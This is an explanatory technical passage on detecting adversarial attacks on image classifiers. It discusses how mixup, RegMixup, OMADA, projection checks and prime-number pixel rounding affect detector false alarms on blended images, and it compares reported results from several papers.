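Training with mixup could remove a false alarm from a detector based on mutual information. In the earlier two-class example, the models' disagreement about the double exposure gave a mutual information of 0.637. If mixup trained every model to output (0.5, 0.5) for that image, the mutual information would fall to 0. An attack would still stand out if it moved the image in a direction that no blend covers and the models disagreed there. Mixup would not help a detector based on entropy, because the blend's entropy would remain at its maximum.

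Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found in *On Mixup Training* that training networks with mixup on several image collections, including ImageNet, brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. The networks were also less likely to be overconfident on unfamiliar pictures and random noise. The mixed labels were essential, because calibration did not improve when the researchers blended the images but gave each blend only the label of its larger component.

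These results concern ordinary, unfamiliar and random images, and provide little evidence about blended test images. Thulasidasan and colleagues left adversarial examples for later work.

Ordinary mixup trains the network on few of the halfway blends that are most likely to cause false alarms. It draws the mixing proportion λ at random from a beta distribution with a parameter α, and researchers usually choose a small α, such as 0.2, because it gives better accuracy. With α = 0.2, most blends are close to one of the original images, and only about 6% are between 40:60 and 60:40.

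### When mixup raises uncertainty everywhere

Mixup can also make a network uncertain about normal photographs. Pinto and colleagues point out that the mixing weight λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network practically never trains on an unmixed image with a single label. It therefore learns to make uncertain predictions on every input. In their experiment, entropy was high along nearly the whole path between two photographs, including near the ends.

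Their alternative, RegMixup, trains on each ordinary image and a blend, and adds the two losses. Because the ordinary images keep the network accurate, RegMixup can use a much larger α, such as 10 or 20. At α = 10, about 63% of blends are between 40:60 and 60:40. The table compares the methods on a large residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the AUC for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from those in another dataset.

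| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 76.6% | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.864 |
| Mixup | 97.0% | 81.7% | 0.832 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| RegMixup | 97.5% | 83.1% | 0.896 | 0.967 | 0.902 |

Mixup improved accuracy but made unfamiliar photographs harder to detect. Pinto and colleagues contrast this finding with the favourable results of 2019. RegMixup did better than ordinary training on every measure.

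RegMixup kept entropy low for pixel interpolations close to the original photographs and raised it for all those in between. Pinto and colleagues call this an entropy barrier and consider it an advantage because they use heavy blends to represent unfamiliar images. But the barrier would make an entropy-based attack detector raise false alarms on almost every double exposure. RegMixup is therefore more promising for training an ensemble whose detector uses mutual information, though these experiments used a single network and the table includes no attacks.

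More recent measurements suggest that the effect of mixup depends on which score the detector uses. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup, and tested how well different scores identified images from six other datasets. The table gives AUCs averaged over the six.

| Score | Without mixup | With mixup |
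|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.881 | 0.844 |
| Energy, computed from the raw class scores | 0.887 | 0.734 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 | 0.912 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.896 | 0.913 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Hyperspherical confidence mapping | 0.850 | 0.903 |

Mixup harmed the two scores that use only a single network's outputs and slightly helped the two that measure distance from the training data. This fits the explanation of Pinto and colleagues, because making a network less confident on every image affects its class probabilities more directly than the distances between its features. However, two other methods that use the geometry of the features, omitted from the table, also got worse, and one fell from 0.763 to 0.205.

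Choi and colleagues' method had the largest gain. It predicts a direction for each image, with one axis per class, and treats a direction vector shorter than 1 as a sign of uncertainty. A confident "cat" prediction might be (1, 0) and a confident "dog" prediction (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is only 0.707, so a halfway blend should have a high uncertainty score. As with RegMixup, a feature that helps detect unfamiliar images would probably also flag double exposures. The six datasets contained neither blends nor attacks, so the results don't show how any of these scores would rank the two.

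### Training on realistic ambiguous images

Mixup can give a blended image the wrong label. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2019) shows a blend of a 5 and a 2 that looks like an 8. Mixup splits the label between "5" and "2" and gives "8" a probability of 0, which trains the network to rule out "8" for an image that looks like one.

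Their method, OMADA, generates ambiguous images that should stay on the data manifold:

1. Train an encoder and a decoder, together with a classifier that labels images from their latent codes.
2. Take the code of a real image and change it in small steps so that the latent classifier moves towards another class.
3. Decode points along this path into images.
4. Label each image with the latent classifier's probabilities for its code.
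5. Train the final image classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images.

The second step uses an adversarial attack on the latent classifier to find ambiguous images. A straight line between two codes can pass through regions that belong to a third class, but the attack tends to go around them because entering them would increase its error.

On CIFAR-10, OMADA reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.2% to 1.4% with one network and from 3.4% to 2.1% with another. Patel and colleagues also found that it made confidence better at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, raising the AUC from 0.908 to 0.925 for the first network and from 0.902 to 0.924 for the second. Choosing more images from the most ambiguous parts of each path raised the AUCs further, to 0.974 and 0.983. Replacing those images' mixed labels with single ones lowered them to 0.912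 and 0.964, so the mixed labels contributed much of the improvement.

OMADA should help most with latent interpolations. In the earlier Mahalanobis example, adding ambiguous digits to the training data made the latent interpolation look less suspicious than the attack, but did not do the same for the pixel interpolation. OMADA's images resemble single objects, so training on them would not make pixel interpolations, which look like double exposures, any less unusual.

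Patel and colleagues did not report how their networks respond to pixel blends, and they leave images slightly off the manifold for future study. Attack detectors have the most trouble telling those images apart. A network could be trained on both OMADA images and mixup blends, but each covers only its own kind of image, so compressed, pixelated or mirrored photographs could still cause false alarms.

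### Projecting an image and checking the prediction again

A projection check compares the classifier's predictions before and after an autoencoder reconstructs the image. If the autoencoder has learned the data manifold, reconstruction should move an off-manifold image back towards it. The label of an attacked 3 might then change from "7" to "3", while a clean 3 should keep its label.

MagNet, an earlier defence, uses this idea in two ways. Its detector looks for differences between an image and its reconstruction, and its "reformer" passes the reconstruction to the classifier to try to restore the right label. *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) adds a detector that estimates how much information the prediction on the original image gives about the prediction on the reconstruction. This form of mutual information measures agreement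 between two predictions rather than disagreement between sampled models, so a low value suggests an attack.

Hsu and colleagues use an image generator to redraw the input as each possible class, then record what the classifier predicts for each version. They combine these predictions with the class probabilities for the original image to estimate how closely the predictions for the original and redrawn images are related. They set the threshold on this estimate to flag 0.5% of ordinary images.

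Hsu and colleagues counted a defence as successful if a detector flagged the attack or the classifier labelled its reconstruction correctly. On MNIST, their addition raised MagNet's success rate from 90.0% to 98.0% against a medium-strength attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small overall change that causes an error. Against an elastic-net attack, which also tends to concentrate its changes in fewer pixels, the rate rose from 16.2% to 47.4%. On CIFAR-10, the gain never exceeded 3.8 percentage points. They suspect this was partly because the generator produced poorer pictures of CIFAR-10 objects.

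The attackers in these tests knew the classifier but not the defence, so an attacker who targeted both could do better. Hsu and colleagues did not test interpolations. The invented predictions below show how interpolations might score on a simpler check that measures only the change in the probability of "3".

| Image | Before projection | After projection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
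| 3 attacked so that the label is "7" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Latent interpolation between a 3 and a 7 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Blend of 80% of a 3 and 20% of a 7 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Halfway blend, classifier undecided | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Halfway blend, classifier confident of "7" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The autoencoder can reproduce the latent interpolation, so projection hardly changes it. The 80:20 blend may leave the manifold, but it also passes the check because the classifier and the autoencoder both favour the 3. A distance score could flag this blend, so the projection check avoids some of that score's false alarms.

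The table's entries for the halfway blends are based on the assumption that the autoencoder keeps the 3 and removes the 7. If it reproduced both digits instead, the prediction would barely change and the blend would pass. If it keeps only one, the result depends on the classifier's first prediction. If that prediction has a probability of 0.50, the probability can change by at most 0.50, so a threshold of 0.60 would let the blend through and still catch the attack. But if the classifier was confident of "7" at first, the test can't distinguish the blend from the attack.

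This suggests combining the check with training on blends. RegMixup makes a network undecided about halfway blends, which would produce the smaller change. The threshold would also have to be fairly high. If it were chosen only to flag 0.5% of ordinary digits, it could be much lower than 0.50, because ordinary digits hardly change. The combination is plausible, but these numbers are invented, and it would need to be tested, especially on photographs, where autoencoders tend to be less accurate.

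### Rounding pixels to prime numbers

Kaul and colleagues compare two representations of an image without trying to return it to the manifold. One is the network's usual features. For the other, they multiply each pixel value by a power of ten and round the result to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether they round up or down. For example, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the rounded value is 0.37 or 0.41.

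The detector is based on the idea that a small attack moves an image far in feature space but has less effect on its position among the rounded images. In both representations, the detector finds the image's nearest neighbours in a reference set and the nearest cluster centre. It then measures how the two sets of neighbours differ in spacing and class labels. A classifier trained on clean and attacked images uses six such measurements to decide whether the image is adversarial.

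Kaul and colleagues report detection accuracies above 95% for 12 of 13 attacks on CIFAR-10. They also claim that the detector does not mistake natural corruption for an attack. They tested this on a benchmark with many kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and JPEG compression, but they give results only for Gaussian noise, with an accuracy of 96.43%, an AUC of 0.99, a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.96.

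These figures don't establish the claim, because the paper doesn't specify which images the detector was supposed to flag. If the test compared equal numbers of attacks and noisy images, the detector flagged 96% of the attacks and only about 3% of the noisy images, which would be an excellent result. If it compared equal numbers of noisy and clean images, the detector flagged 96% of the noisy images. The paper gives no separate false-positive rate that would settle the question.

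Other results in the paper give some reason for doubt. It counts some simple image changes as attacks, and the detector flagged 73% of images given a fixed amount of Gaussian blur, 95% of those rotated by 8 degrees and 96% of those with five pixels changed at random. Such changes can make a classifier err, and the paper shows a blurred car that the network labelled a truck. But they can also happen by accident, so a detector that learns to flag them may raise false alarms on badly focused or slightly tilted photographs.

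The experiments include no interpolated images. A double exposure may well have neighbours in feature space from both of its classes, whereas clean images usually have neighbours from only one. The detector could therefore flag the double exposure as an attack.

### Adding a category for attacks

A detector could have three outputs: ordinary, out-of-distribution and adversarial. The method of Sun and colleagues also has three categories, but they describe why a classifier is uncertain, and none is reserved for attacks. A separate category for attacks would need a measurement that differs between attacks and harmless off-manifold images, which the projection check might provide. A system could first use feature density to find unusual images, then call an image adversarial only if projection changed a confident label to a different confident label.

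A system could report an attack only when the classifier confidently labels an image but gives a different label to an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. This system would not flag a double exposure that left the classifier undecided, but a picture of a shoe could still cause a false alarm. The classifier might confidently call the shoe a 2, and an autoencoder trained on digits might turn it into something like a 0, so the system would report an attack.

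Overall accuracy would be a poor way to judge such a detector. Suppose it correctly labels 99.9% of ordinary images, 95% of harmless off-manifold images and 90% of attacks, and labels the rest of the ordinary and off-manifold images "adversarial". Its accuracy would be about 95% on a test with equal numbers of each kind. In the earlier example of a service that receives a million images, it would correctly report 90 of the 100 attacks, but it would also report 500 of the 10,000 harmless off-manifold images and 990 ordinary ones. Only about 6% of its reports would be attacks, compared with about 1% for the earlier detector with two outputs.

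The 95% would also be hard to maintain outside the test. A detector that learns its categories from examples needs examples of harmless unusual images. Yun and colleagues found that a threshold set on one kind of harmless change could fail badly on another. If the examples included double exposures but no heavily compressed files, the detector might classify those files as attacks.
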